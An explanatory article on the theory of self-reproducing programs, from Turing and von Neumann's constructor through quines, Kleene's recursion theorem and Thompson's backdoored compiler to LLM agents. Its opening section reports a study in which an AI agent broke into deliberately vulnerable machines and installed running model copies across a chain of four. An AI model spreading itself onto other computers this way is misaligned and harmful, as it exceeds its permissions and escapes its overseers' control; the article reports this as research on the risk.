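# Theories of Self-Reproducing Programs, from von Neumann to Computer Viruses and AI Agents

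## What it means for a program to copy itself

A self-reproducing program is a computer program that makes working copies of itself when it runs. The theory of such programs dates from the late 1940s, when the mathematician John von Neumann sketched a machine that could build another machine like itself. Over the following decades, logicians and computer scientists added programs that print their own text, formal definitions of the computer virus, and digital organisms that mutate and evolve inside a computer. Since about 2024, the theory has also covered software agents built on large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce text. Some of these agents can move their own files to another computer and run them there.

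The word "copy" covers very different events. When someone duplicates a file, the operating system reads the file's bytes and writes the same bytes elsewhere on the disk. The process is the same whether the file holds a photograph, a shopping list or a program.

A quine is a program that takes no input and prints its own source code, character for character. It does nothing else, so the copy runs only if someone saves the text and runs it.

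*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a third case. The researchers started an AI agent on one machine with a single prompt. The agent broke into a second machine, which the researchers had deliberately made vulnerable, then installed and started a copy of its language model there. That copy did the same to a third machine, and the third machine's copy did the same to a fourth, where the researchers ended the run.

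It is hard to say which of these reproduced itself. One reason to exclude the duplicated file is that the operating system did all the copying, but the agent also relied on other software. It issued commands, and ordinary file-transfer software moved the bytes. If the duplicated file is a one-line script that makes the operating system copy that same script, the bytes move exactly as before, but the file's contents now start the copying. The quine composes its own text, so it is arguably a purer case than the agent, but the copy it produces is inert. In the agent experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 could not transfer their own models, which outsiders can reach only over the internet, so the researchers had them install a Qwen model instead. In those cases, the agent did the copying, but it copied a different model from the one it ran on.

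Here, copying means any process that produces another instance of an object, whatever carries it out. Self-reproduction is copying in which the object's own machinery does the work and the copy can do the same again. A replicator is anything whose copies can themselves be copied, whatever does the copying. A photograph on a disk is therefore a replicator that does not reproduce itself. Whether the quine and the agent reproduce themselves depends on what counts as their own machinery, because every program needs a machine to run it.

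### Turing machines, interpreters and cellular automata

The standard mathematical model of a computer comes from Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*. A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. At every moment it is in one of finitely many states. A rule takes the current state and the symbol under the head, and gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. In symbols, the table is a function

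δ: Q × Σ → Σ × {L, R} × Q

where Q is the set of states, Σ the set of symbols, and L and R are left and right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives a tiny example that runs on a tape of 0s. In state 1 the head writes 0, moves right and goes to state 2; in state 2 it writes 1, moves right and goes back to state 1. The tape fills up with 010101 and so on without end.

A function is computable if some table of rules makes such a machine work out the function's values, with no limit on time or tape. Addition is computable. To add 3 and 4, the machine starts with four 1s and five 1s on its tape, separated by a single 0 (a number n takes n + 1 marks). It erases the first 1, changes the 0 to a 1, then goes back and erases one more 1. This leaves eight 1s, which stand for 7. Most computer scientists accept that a Turing machine can compute anything a mechanical procedure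 can. Turing also proved that no machine can answer certain precisely stated questions about machines, and similar results later established limits on virus detection.

The important idea for copying in Turing's paper is that a program can itself be data. He wrote each rule in letters: state i becomes D followed by i copies of A, and symbol j becomes D followed by j copies of C. The rule "in state 1, reading symbol 0, write symbol 0, move right, go to state 2" becomes DADDRDAA, or 31335311 with one digit for each letter. Turing then designed a universal machine, which starts with a description of this kind on its tape and does, step by step, what the described machine would do. It can also compare, mark, erase and copy stretches of text without following them as instructions. De Mol (2025), in *Notes to Turing Machines*, connects this treatment of programs as data with later stored-program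 computers.

A description is a stored encoding that a machine can both interpret and copy, and von Neumann's design depends on the machine doing both.

An interpreter is a program that reads the text of another program and carries it out. It is the everyday version of the universal machine. A Python script does nothing until the Python interpreter reads it, so the interpreter is the script's host. A host is the machine, interpreter or system that runs a replicator and supplies what the replicator does not carry.

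A Turing machine cannot make a second Turing machine. It can write out its own description, but it cannot produce another head or tape. In *Self-Reproducing Ideas*, Gershenfeld calls this separation of the stored data from the head that processes it "unphysical". Von Neumann instead had his machine read and write structures made of the same materials as the machine itself, according to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines in the mid-20th century. He had the outline by 1948, but *John von Neumann's Cellular Automata* dates his use of a grid later.

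That grid was a cellular automaton: a set of cells, each in one of a finite number of states, which all update together in discrete steps by one local rule. A cell's next state depends only on the present states of the cells in its neighbourhood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata* explains this with a row of students in a classroom. A student wears a hat to the next class if exactly one of the two students beside her wears one now. Start with one hat in the middle, write 1 for a hat and 0 for none, and the first four classes look like this:

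```
0001000
0010100
0100010
1010101
```

Von Neumann's automaton is two-dimensional, and its cells have 29 states instead of two. The machine, its description and its offspring are all patterns of cells in the same grid, whereas a Turing machine's head is separate from its tape. The local rule governs how these patterns change, as the laws of physics do for real machines.

### The parts of an agent

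An AI agent has more varied parts than a Turing machine. Its central part is the model, which consists mainly of weights. These are numbers, stored in a file, that determine how the model behaves. Training sets them, rather than a programmer choosing each one. The Qwen model that spread across four machines has about 27 billion weights.

The weights do nothing until inference software loads them and performs the arithmetic. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the steps for a coding agent made by OpenAI. The software turns the input text into tokens, which are whole numbers that stand for pieces of text, and runs them through the model. It then samples new tokens one after another, turns those back into text, and stops. According to the glossary in Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a model alone has no memory between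 calls and no loop. It can output a request to use a tool, but something else has to run the tool.

A language model generates text, and it can act on a computer through a harness, an ordinary program that calls the model repeatedly. If the model's output is a request to run a command, the harness runs it, adds the result to the input and calls the model again. If the output is a final answer, the harness ends the turn. *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark for self-replication in language models, defines an agent as a language model that can act autonomously and use tools, and rules out self-replication in practice for a model without tools.

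The prompt is the text of instructions that the model receives, and usage differs on whether it is part of the harness. In *SIA*, Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues (2026) split an agent into weights and everything else, so their "harness" includes the standing instructions. Hugging Face puts the instructions under "scaffolding" and keeps "harness" for the loop, while Anthropic uses the two words for the same thing. When discussing copying, it seems better to keep the prompt separate, as Air and colleagues do when they list prompts, weights and harness as the things an agent has to transfer. The prompt often states the task, so two agents with identical weights and harnesses can do quite different things under different prompts.

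The memory files come last. Within a single run, an agent's memory is the text that still fits in the context window, the limited amount the model can process in one call. Anything meant to last longer goes into storage outside the model, and the harness returns the relevant parts to the prompt when needed.

Only the weights are learned. The inference software and the harness are ordinary programs whose source code a person can read, and the prompt and memory files are mostly plain text. This distinction is slightly less sharp in the system that Hebbar and colleagues built, where one agent both rewrites another agent's harness and starts further training of its weights. But the rewritten harness is still readable code.

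The older theory deals with programs whose text determines what they do. In an agent, much of the behaviour comes from the model's weights, and Hintze (2026) observes in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that a model normally cannot read its own weights. An agent that copies itself uses only the name and location of the very large file that holds them, whereas a quine produces every character of its copy.

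### Four questions for any definition

Definitions of self-reproduction differ mainly in which facts of a case count as relevant. The differences concern four questions: what is copied, what does the copying, what the host supplies, and what can vary and be inherited.

| | Duplicated file | Quine | Agent on a second machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is copied | The bytes | The source text | Weights, harness and prompt |
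| What does the copying | The operating system | The program, while the interpreter runs it | The agent chooses the commands; standard tools move the bytes |
| What the host supplies | Disk, file system, copy command | Interpreter, and someone to save and run the output | Processors, operating system, network |
| What can vary and be inherited | Any change to the bytes | Some changes to the text, if the result still prints itself | Changes to the harness, prompt or memory files; to the weights only if something alters them |

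A program that copies itself may copy its text, its running process or its abilities, and it can copy one without another. For example, if an AI agent copies its weights and harness to a new machine but leaves behind its prompt and memory files, the copy has the same abilities but no task and no record of what the agent did before. Whether the copy is the same agent is partly a matter of choice, so a definition of self-copying has to state explicitly what counts as the same agent.

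Some things are called self-reproducing even though their environment does most of the copying. The extreme case comes from Nils Aall Barricelli, who in 1953 ran the first evolution experiments on a computer. His earliest system, which he worked out by hand, was a row of squares, some of them holding whole numbers. *From Idea to Reality* describes its update rule, which copied each number n into the square n places away. The rule made more copies over time, and mutations occurred when two numbers landed on the same square. Barricelli called the numbers self-reproducing, although the rule did all the copying and a number's value only set the distance.

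Hintze argues that requiring a true self-reproducer to do without outside help would exclude everything. Humans need a mate and amino acids that their bodies cannot make, and viruses use the whole metabolism of the cell they infect. This argument is convincing, but it shows only that some dependence on a host is compatible with self-reproduction. It does not settle how much dependence is too much, and judging by Barricelli's numbers, there seems to be a limit. A useful definition therefore has to list what the host provides.

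Evolution requires heritable variation, meaning differences between individuals that pass to their offspring, while reproduction does not. Von Neumann set aside crystal growth as a trivial sort of self-reproduction and wanted machines that could undergo inheritable mutations as well as make others like themselves. Either property can occur without the other. Hintze gives the example of bus schedules, which engineers improve by mutating and selecting candidate schedules in a computer, although no schedule can copy itself. Conversely, an agent that copies its weight file exactly replicates without passing on any variation, so selection has no differences to act on. Hintze's conclusion holds for the weights, but if the agent has edited its prompt and memory files and these are copied too, the copy inherits the edits, so there may still be heritable variation.

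### Chronology

- 1936: Alan Turing, universal machine
- 1938: Stephen Kleene, recursion theorem
- 1948: John von Neumann, self-reproducing machine
- 1953: Nils Aall Barricelli, evolving numbers
- 1959: Lionel Penrose, mechanical self-reproduction
- 1966: John von Neumann and Arthur Burks, *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*
- 1970: John Conway, Game of Life
- 1979: Douglas Hofstadter, the word "quine"
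- 1984: Fred Cohen, computer viruses; Christopher Langton, self-reproducing loops
- 1988: Leonard Adleman, abstract theory of viruses
- 1992: Thomas Ray, Tierra
- 1994: Chris Adami and colleagues, Avida
- 1995: Umberto Pesavento, first working version of von Neumann's cellular machine
- 2024: Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, spontaneous replicators; Stav Cohen and colleagues, self-copying prompts; Xudong Pan and colleagues, agents that copy their weights
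- 2025: Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, RepliBench
- 2026: Air and colleagues, chains of agent copies; Arend Hintze, evolving language models

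## Von Neumann's machine that builds itself from a description

Machines usually make things simpler than themselves. A lathe is more complicated than the bolts it cuts. In lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, von Neumann gave a general reason to expect this. A machine that builds another machine must contain a complete description of it, along with rules for building it. The builder therefore seems bound to be more complicated than the machine it builds, and if that machine builds another, each generation should be simpler than the last.

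Living things, by contrast, have offspring as complicated as themselves, and over evolutionary time some descendants have become far more complicated than their ancestors. Von Neumann wanted to know how a machine could be organised to do the same.

### The critical size

Von Neumann used "complication" to mean how difficult and involved an object's activities can be, not how intricate the object looks. He admitted that he could not measure it, so he counted elementary parts as a crude substitute. He conjectured that there was a critical size below which a machine can build only machines simpler than itself, and above which it can build others at least as complicated as itself. He guessed that this size was in the millions of parts for machines made from one or two dozen kinds of simple part, but he said he had no good estimate.

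Any such number depends on what counts as a part. The problem is trivial if the parts are whole organisms, and becomes a chemistry problem if they are atoms. In his 1948 lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, von Neumann pointed out that a single kind of part would be enough if it could do enough different things. He settled on about a dozen kinds as a common-sense compromise. For his later design, whose parts are cells of a grid, *From Idea to Reality* cites a 1955 estimate of about 200,000 cells for the machine and its tape.

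A working design also gives only an upper limit on the critical size. Smaller machines might also work, and von Neumann did not claim that his constructions were minimal. Crystals and Barricelli's numbers multiply with hardly any parts, so the threshold cannot mark where reproduction begins. It makes more sense as a threshold for evolution by natural selection, which is how Rocha (2025) reads it in *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*.

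### Deriving the design

Von Neumann's first version used loose parts. Burks (1969), in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata*, describes an unlimited supply of them drifting at random on the surface of a lake. They include switches and delays for computing, rigid girders, and elements that can move, cut, join or sense other parts. The machine floats among them and picks up what it needs. Its tape is a zigzag chain of girders, in which an extra girder at a joint stands for 1 and a joint without one stands for 0.

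Von Neumann considered a tool that would copy any object by examining it, listing its parts and connections, and building a duplicate. He preferred to work from a tape for two reasons. A machine's parts connect in all directions, so it is hard to keep track of which ones the tool has already listed. He later added a more basic reason, which is that the tool has to prod each part and watch the response, and this may set off a working machine and change it during copying, while a tape stays the same. He also suspected that a machine inspecting itself would run into logical paradoxes, though he did not prove this.

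Write φ(X) for the description of a machine X. The design needs three components.

The constructor, A, reads the description φ(X) and builds X. It is the counterpart of Turing's universal machine because it is a fixed device that can follow any description. A can build things larger than itself because a larger object has a longer description.

The copier, B, reads φ(X) and produces another φ(X) without interpreting the description. Von Neumann compared it to an ordinary machine for duplicating punched tape.

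The controller, C, runs A and B in turn, attaches the new tape to the new machine, and cuts the pair loose. The three together do this:

(A + B + C) + φ(X) → X + φ(X)

So far nothing has reproduced itself, because X could be any machine at all. But A + B + C is also a machine made of the same parts, so it has a description too. Putting it in place of X gives

(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) → (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C)

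and the machine has built another like itself, with a tape of its own.

Von Neumann pointed out that each step in this construction depends only on things that already exist, although it looks circular. He specified A, B and C before choosing any particular X. An engineer could build A + B + C first, then write down its description, and then attach the tape.

In the 1949 lectures, both A and B destroy the tape they read. If B makes only two tapes from the original, A uses up one and the offspring gets the other, so the parent cannot reproduce again. In Rocha's account, B makes three tapes, and the parent keeps the third. This problem doesn't arise in the 1948 lecture, because A builds first, the tape survives, and B then copies it for the offspring.

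### Why the machine uses the description twice

A interprets the description, and B copies it without interpreting it. *From Idea to Reality* treats this double use as the fundamental idea of the design because it prevents an infinite regress.

The regress arises because the offspring needs a tape as well as a body. If A had to build the tape in the same way as everything else, the tape would have to describe itself, including the part that describes the tape, and so on without end. In his grid version, von Neumann needed at least 2n + 12 cells of tape to describe a rectangle of n cells, so a machine could never hold its own description inside the area described.

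The tape needs to describe only A + B + C, not itself, because B copies the tape for the offspring. B has a fixed size, but it can copy a tape of any length because it works one symbol at a time.

Without B, the parent could still build A + C, but this otherwise complete machine would have no tape, so it could build nothing and the line would end after one generation. Without A, the parent would keep copying the tape but build no machines. Each tape would be a replicator in the sense used here, like the duplicated file, but all the copying would depend on one machine that nothing could replace. Von Neumann remarked that none of the three components reproduces itself, although the combination does.

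Cells turned out to be organised in much the same way. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) matches A to ribosomes, which build proteins from genetic instructions, B to the enzymes that copy DNA, C to the molecules that switch genes on and off, and the description to the DNA. Von Neumann proposed his scheme before Watson and Crick published the structure of DNA in 1953, though biologists already had evidence that DNA carried genetic information. Rocha quotes the biologist Sydney Brenner on how easy it was to miss the distinction between the description and the machinery that carries it out, as the physicist Erwin Schrödinger did in 1944 when he described chromosomes as both the architect's plan and the builder's craft.

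Von Neumann also said that the comparison with genes is imperfect, because his tape specifies the offspring completely, while a gene probably gives only general cues and relies on the cell for the rest.

### What the offspring inherits

The double use of the tape also determines which changes are heritable. The machine can include a fourth part, D, which can be any machinery that does not interfere with A, B and C. If the tape describes all four parts, the machine reproduces itself and also makes a D.

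Suppose an accident damages D in one machine but leaves the tape intact. The machine builds its offspring from the tape, so the offspring has a normal D. Now suppose that the accident changes the tape instead, so that it describes a slightly different part, D′. The parent is unaffected, but its offspring is not:

(A + B + C + D) + φ(A + B + C + D′) → (A + B + C + D′) + φ(A + B + C + D′)

The offspring has D′ and a tape that describes D′, so all its descendants will have D′ too. A change to the tape's description of A, B or C usually leaves the offspring unable to reproduce. Von Neumann likened this to biology, since most random mutations would be lethal but some would be harmless and heritable.

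If the copier, B, is damaged and starts writing wrong symbols, the damage can affect all of the machine's descendants, because they inherit the miscopied text. They do not inherit the damage to B itself unless the text happens to describe it.

D also allows a lineage to become more complicated. A can build anything that has a description in the right code, so A, B and C need not change when D does. If the tape changes to describe a more complicated D′, a parent with a simple D will produce offspring more complicated than itself.

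This gets around the argument about lathes rather than refuting it. The builder still has to contain a complete description of what it builds, and the parent and its tape together are no simpler than the offspring. But a tape can gain content through a random change, so nobody has to build a more complicated builder first. The design does not show that such changes will add up to anything useful. When von Neumann later listed the questions his theory should answer, he promised positive answers on construction and self-reproduction, but said that the question of whether machines could evolve towards greater efficiency first needed a clearer formulation.

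### The 29-state grid and its first implementation

The floating parts were hard to describe exactly, because the rules would have had to cover how a machine finds a drifting girder, lines it up and holds it while another element welds it. Burks thought these details were too far from real chemistry to be interesting and contributed nothing to questions of organisation. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam suggested a grid of cells instead, which led to the 29-state cellular automaton. Each of its square cells has four neighbours, and the states fall into five kinds.

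| Kind of state | Number | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 1 | Empty space |
| Ordinary transmission | 8 | Carries pulses in one of four directions; either resting or excited |
| Special transmission | 8 | Carries pulses in the same way, and can erase ordinary transmission and confluent cells |
| Confluent | 4 | Combines, delays and splits pulses |
| Sensitised | 8 | Temporary stages while a blank cell turns into another kind |

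Only patterns of states move across this grid. To build, the machine extends an arm, a pair of transmission lines, into blank space and sends coded pulses along it. The pattern of pulses determines which of nine kinds of resting cell a blank cell becomes. Pulses can also turn cells back into blanks, so the machine can retract the arm. In von Neumann's coding, the tape gives the position and size of a rectangle, followed by the intended state of each cell inside it.

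Von Neumann died in 1957 with the manuscript unfinished, and Burks completed it. No computer of the time could have run the design. Umberto Pesavento built the first working version with Renato Nobili in 1994. *An Implementation of von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, Pesavento's 1995 paper, describes a machine that uses 32 states instead of 29. Von Neumann's rules do not let signal lines cross directly, so he had to design a bulky device to get around this. Pesavento's three extra states let pulses cross in a single cell, which made the machine much smaller.

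The two uses of the tape are easy to see in this version. The machine first scans the tape to find where the copy should go and how long it will be. It then copies the tape one bit at a time. For a 1 the arm writes a mark and steps back, and for a 0 it only steps back. Finally, the machine reads the same tape again in groups of five bits, and each group is now a command. For example, 11001 moves the arm to the right, and 11101 sends the pulse that starts the finished machine. In one demonstration that Pesavento published, construction took 449,127 steps, including about 140,000 for copying the tape and about 127,000 for building from it.

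Pesavento's machine is a universal constructor, meaning it can build any machine that fits in the grid and can be described on a finite tape. Barry McMullin, whom Freitas and Merkle quote, points out that von Neumann considered only machines that are at rest when construction ends. In other settings, it may be hard to ensure that a "universal" constructor can build itself.

*From Idea to Reality* notes that the design also leaves out much that a physical machine would need, including fuel, energy and any means of self-repair. Pesavento considers such machines poor models of living things because they are rigidly deterministic and cannot tolerate faults. Rocha accepts that the implementations are brittle but attributes this to the programming medium rather than the scheme, since cells seem to use the same scheme and are quite robust. Rocha seems right about the logic of A, B and C, but this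 does not show how to build a robust artificial version.

### Rosen's paradox

In 1959 the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen argued that the idea of a self-reproducing machine contained a paradox. He treated a machine as a function, a rule that assigns an output to each input. To define a function, one must first specify its possible outputs. But a machine that reproduces itself is one of its own outputs, so one can't specify the outputs without already having the function. Standard set theory rules this out, because it treats a function as a set of input-output pairs and does not allow a set to contain itself, even several layers down.

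The best reply is that von Neumann's constructor outputs an arrangement of parts, not a function. One can list every finite pattern of cells on the grid without knowing what any of them does. The constructor's function maps tapes to patterns from that list, and one of those patterns is a machine that carries out the same function. The pattern and the function are different objects, so nothing contains itself. Kleene's recursion theorem, which the next section explains, relies on a similar distinction between a program's text and what it computes.

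Under the standard axioms, Rosen's argument does rule out a function that literally outputs itself. Other axioms allow such a function without contradiction, and von Neumann's machine does not need one.

### Reproduction or evolvability?

A universal constructor is far more than is needed just to make a machine reproduce. Freitas and Merkle quote McMullin as calling it "absurdly overkill" for this purpose. Christopher Langton's loops, small patterns from 1984, copy themselves on a grid but are not universal constructors.

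McMullin argues in *John von Neumann and the Evolutionary Growth of Complexity* (2000) that von Neumann wanted to know how complicated machines could arise from simpler ones, and that self-reproduction was one part of the answer. On this reading, universality is useful because it lets one constructor build both simple and complicated machines. Small changes to the tape could then lead from one machine to another while A, B and C stayed the same.

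Von Neumann's own words are good evidence that self-reproduction was not his goal. He began with the puzzle about complication and wanted a definition of self-reproduction that included heritable mutations. Rocha reads the Illinois lectures the same way and blames the published book for the opposite impression. According to *From Idea to Reality*, von Neumann hoped that evolving machines would eventually solve difficult practical problems.

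But this claim is about what he was trying to do, and the finished mathematics covers less. A universal constructor guarantees that a more complicated machine has a description, but not that a series of small changes leads to that description with a working machine at every stage. Rocha notes a trade-off, which he takes from the biologist Michael Conrad. If a description has to specify everything precisely, almost any change to it will do damage. If the parts' own behavior determines more of the result, the description can change more safely, but evolution can reach fewer possible machines. Von Neumann's grid is an extreme case of precise specification, so it is probably a poor place to look for the evolution he had in mind.

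### A neural network that rebuilds a stored network

Von Neumann planned further models after the grid, including one built from idealised nerve cells. According to Freitas and Merkle, he left no completed work on the nerve-cell model, so its details are mostly guesswork. A recent construction does something similar with a type of artificial neuron that he knew well.

The neuron is the threshold unit that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed in the 1940s. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a fixed number called the bias, and outputs 1 if the total is zero or more and 0 otherwise. With two inputs, each with a weight of 1, and a bias of −2, the unit outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1.

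Norton (2026), in *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks*, uses only the weights −1, 0 and 1. A host network has fixed weights and a changing state, a long string of 0s and 1s that stores a second network as data. The stored network is a list of 26-bit records, one for each unit. Each record gives the unit's two weights and bias, the two places where it reads its inputs, and the place where it writes its output. At every step the host reads one record and does what that unit would do. The host therefore corresponds to the rule of von Neumann's grid, and the stored network to a pattern of cells.

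Norton's self-reproducing network has 143 records, or 3,718 bits. Its description takes only 3,150 bits because a four-bit code replaces the eight bits that hold each unit's weights and bias. The storage is a ring of banks, each with its own tape. The network reads its tape once to build a network in the next bank, and again to copy the tape for that network. It then passes control to the new network, which does the same in the following bank. With banks just large enough for 143 records, each generation takes 1,064,635 steps.

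The copies are exact, including their weights and biases. The same 143 records will build any other stored network that fits in a bank if they are given its description. Norton also built a much larger version that reproduces in the same way, in which the stored network is a general-purpose computer with 36,080 records.

Norton proved these results in Rocq, a program that checks proofs. They show that a neural network can be a universal constructor and that one network's activity can reproduce another network's weights without error. Norton notes that classical theorems already implied that such networks exist. The explicit design, with its exact sizes and proven limits on noise, is new.

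The ring limits the population. Once every bank holds a copy, each new copy replaces an old one, and the whole system repeats the same sequence of states. Only one copy runs at a time. Because every copy is identical, there is no heritable variation, and so none of the evolution that McMullin takes to have been the point.

The exactness depends on every unit's total being a whole number when there is no noise, so that a disturbance smaller than one half cannot change any output. Using several copies of each unit increases this margin. If units give wrong outputs at random, this protection works only below a certain error rate, which falls as units take more inputs.

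None of this shows that a trained network can reproduce itself, because Norton designed the weights and the proofs do not imply that training would ever produce a constructor. Trained networks also lack the whole-number weights that the guarantee depends on. When the general-purpose computer is run directly as a network, Norton's guarantee for every possible run requires each nonzero weight to be within 1/512 of its intended value, even if all the zero weights and biases are exact. Norton's only remark about trained networks is that a network loses information in every generation if it outputs only an approximation of its weights. An agent that copies its weight file avoids this loss only because its network never has to output the weights.

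## Quines and the theorem behind them

A program that prints its own text seems to face the same regress as a tape that describes itself. In Python, `print('hello')` prints the word hello. Printing that line takes a longer line, `print("print('hello')")`, and printing the longer line takes one longer still. A program of this form is always longer than its output.

A quine avoids the regress by using one piece of text twice. Chang and Lipson (2018), in *Neural Network Quine*, give this example:

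```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s%%s)'
print(s%s)
```

The first line only stores data, giving the name `s` to the text between the quotation marks. In that text, `\n` stands for a line break, `%r` marks a gap, and `%%` becomes a single percent sign when Python fills the gap.

The second line prints the result of `s%s`. This expression uses the stored text as a template and fills the gap with the same text, written as it would appear in a program, with quotation marks and with the line break spelled `\n`. The result begins with `s = ` and the quoted text, which together form the program's first line. The rest is a line break and the second line, `print(s%s)`.

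Python therefore interprets the stored text once, as a template, and copies it once, into that template, much as von Neumann's machine interprets and copies its tape. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) matches the parts of a similar quine to his design: `%r` is the copier, the step that fills in the template is the constructor, and `print` is the controller.

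The rules of inheritance match too. Python ignores anything after a `#`, so a quine can carry a comment:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s%%s) # red'
print(s%s) # red
```

If someone changes "red" to "blue" on the second line only, the change is lost after one generation, because the output says "red" in both places. A change made only in the quoted text lasts, and the output and every later copy say "blue" in both places. In either case, the edited program is not quite a quine, because its output differs from its own text, but its output is one. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, says that his own example in C is also not quite self-reproducing but produces a program that is. He adds that such a program can carry any amount of "excess baggage".

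The definition of a quine also has some awkward cases. An empty Python file qualifies trivially, because it contains nothing and prints nothing. Chang and Lipson mention a chain of programs in 128 languages, where each program prints the next and the last prints the first. None of the 128 is a quine, but running each output in turn eventually reproduces the program that was run first.

### Kleene's recursion theorem

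Every general-purpose programming language has quines, not just Python. This follows from a theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938. Its statement and proof take up the last two lines of a section in a short note, according to *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem* (Moschovakis, 2010).

Let f be any computable function that turns every program text into a program text. The theorem is that some program e behaves exactly as the program f(e) does. In symbols,

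φ_e ≃ φ_f(e)

where φ_p is the function that program p computes. The sign ≃ means that on every input, the two programs either give the same output or both run forever.

The texts e and f(e) can still differ. If f adds a blank line to the end of every program, it changes each program's text but not its behavior. If f makes each program add 1 to its final answer, e can never give an answer, because that answer would have to equal itself plus 1. The theorem still holds, because e and f(e) both run forever.

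The proof needs three definitions.

1. For any program u, let d(u) be the text of a program that does the following on input x: run u with u's own text as input, treat the output as a program, and run that program on x. Writing d(u) only requires pasting u into a fixed template, so d is computable even if u never finishes.
2. Let v be a program that takes a text u and outputs f(d(u)). Such a program exists because f and d are both computable.
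3. Let e be d(v).

When e runs on an input x, it first runs v on v's own text, by the definition of d. This gives f(d(v)), by the definition of v. Since d(v) is e, the result is f(e). Finally, e runs f(e) on x, so e behaves as f(e) does.

This is essentially the proof that Zhang and colleagues give in an appendix. It proves that e exists and also shows how to construct it, since one fixed procedure produces e from any program for f. Moschovakis reports that when students asked Kleene how he had found his proof, he replied, perhaps jokingly, that he had just "fiddled around".

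To get a quine, let f(t) be a program that prints the text t. The theorem gives a program e that behaves as f(e) does. Since f(e) prints e, e prints its own text. The Python example has the same structure. The program e contains the text v as quoted data, and the template around v applies v to itself, as `s%s` does with the stored text. Moschovakis uses the theorem to obtain a Turing machine that starts on a blank tape and writes out its own description.

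### Computing with one's own text

A program can do more with its own text than print it. Fenner (2024), in *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation*, states a version closer to Kleene's original. For any program A that takes two inputs, there is a program R that, on any input w, does what A does when given R's own text and w.

This follows from the version above by letting f(t) be a program that takes an input w and runs A on t and w. The resulting e is the R that Fenner describes. The converse also holds, so the two versions are equivalent. Fenner credits the version with f to Hartley Rogers and says that some authors confuse the two.

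In Python, three lines are enough for a program that computes something from its own text:

```
s = 's = %r\nme = s%%s\nprint(len(me))'
me = s%s
print(len(me))
```

The second line rebuilds the whole program text and calls it `me`. The third line prints its length, which is 63 characters. Code for any other task can replace the last line, as long as the quoted text changes to match. Fenner points out that a Turing machine doesn't start with its own description on its tape, so it has to compute the description first, as the second line does here.

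Fenner uses a program's access to its own length to prove that no computer program can always shorten other programs as far as possible. Suppose one could. Then a second program could list infinitely many programs, each the shortest possible for its task. A third program, R, could go through this list until it finds a program longer than R itself, and then do whatever that program does. R would do the same task but be shorter, so the listed program could not have been the shortest.

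### Carrying, reading or inspecting

A quine contains its own description, but a program can also get its text by reading the file it is stored in. In Python, the single line `print(open(__file__).read(), end='')` prints its own file. Programmers usually call this cheating because the operating system supplies the text, but most real software would copy itself this way. Unlike a quine, such a program will print text that differs from the code it is running if someone edits the file after the program starts but before it reads the file.

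A machine can also reproduce by inspecting its own body. Von Neumann doubted this would work, but *Automation self-reference* (Laing, 1977) refuted one of his conjectures by presenting a design for a machine that reproduces without starting from a description of itself.

Laing's machines are chains of simple parts that slide along one another. In the version that Freitas and Merkle describe, the machine first builds temporary helpers. One moves along the original chain and identifies its parts, and the others use this information to produce a description of the whole chain. A destroyer in the chain then removes the helpers, a constructor builds the copy from the description, and the destroyer removes the description. The machine therefore makes a new description for each copy instead of inheriting one.

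Von Neumann's machine does not pass on damage to its body if the tape is intact, but Laing's machine builds its offspring by inspecting itself, so it would copy the damage. Freitas and Merkle cite Peter Silcox's warning that this could be dangerous. If the damaged part was there to prevent the machine from evolving, all its descendants would lack that protection.

Inspection is also harder when a machine is more complicated or cannot stay still while being inspected. It is most practical when every part is already information or carries something like a serial number. A computer file meets this condition unusually well because a program can read every byte without changing it.

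### Thompson's compiler

A program can reproduce itself by reading its source file only if the file matches the program that is running, and Thompson showed how much the two can differ. A compiler translates source code into the binary instructions that a processor runs. The C compiler is itself written in C, so each new version needs an existing compiler to translate it.

Thompson begins with a harmless example. Suppose programmers want the code `\v` to stand for a character called the vertical tab. The existing compiler does not accept `\v`, so they first write the character's number, 11, into the compiler's source and compile it. They can then replace the 11 in the source with `\v`, because the compiler's binary already contains the number and will copy it into every later compiler.

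He then described a compiler with two hidden additions. One inserted a secret password into the Unix login program whenever the compiler compiled it. The other detected the compiler's own source and inserted both additions into the new binary. To do this, it had to carry its own text, as a quine does. After compiling this version once, a programmer could delete both additions from the source, and every compiler built with the altered binary would still contain them.

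A compiler that printed its own source file would now print an incomplete description of itself, although the hidden code contains a complete description of its own text. The hidden code still depends heavily on its host because it reproduces only when someone uses the altered compiler to build another compiler. Thompson concluded that reading source code, however carefully, cannot protect people from an untrusted program-handling tool.

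### Can a language model be a quine?

A language model's weights are the counterpart of a program's source text, so the question is whether a model could output all its weights when given at most a short fixed prompt.

An ordinary model can't look up its own weights. When it runs, the inference software turns the input tokens into lists of numbers and multiplies these by the weights, layer after layer, until it has a score for each possible next token. The weights affect every score, but they are never part of the input. The second line of the Python quine can refer to the stored text by its name, `s`, but nothing in a model's input gives it a similar way to refer to a weight.

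Size also makes it hard for a neural network to output its own weights. Chang and Lipson point out that a layer with A inputs and B outputs has A × B weights, so a network normally has far more weights than outputs. A language model could get around this by producing its weights one token at a time. But at one weight per token, the Qwen model that copied itself across machines would need at least 27 billion tokens for its 27 billion weights. Zhang and colleagues note that a model's weights are orders of magnitude larger than its context window.

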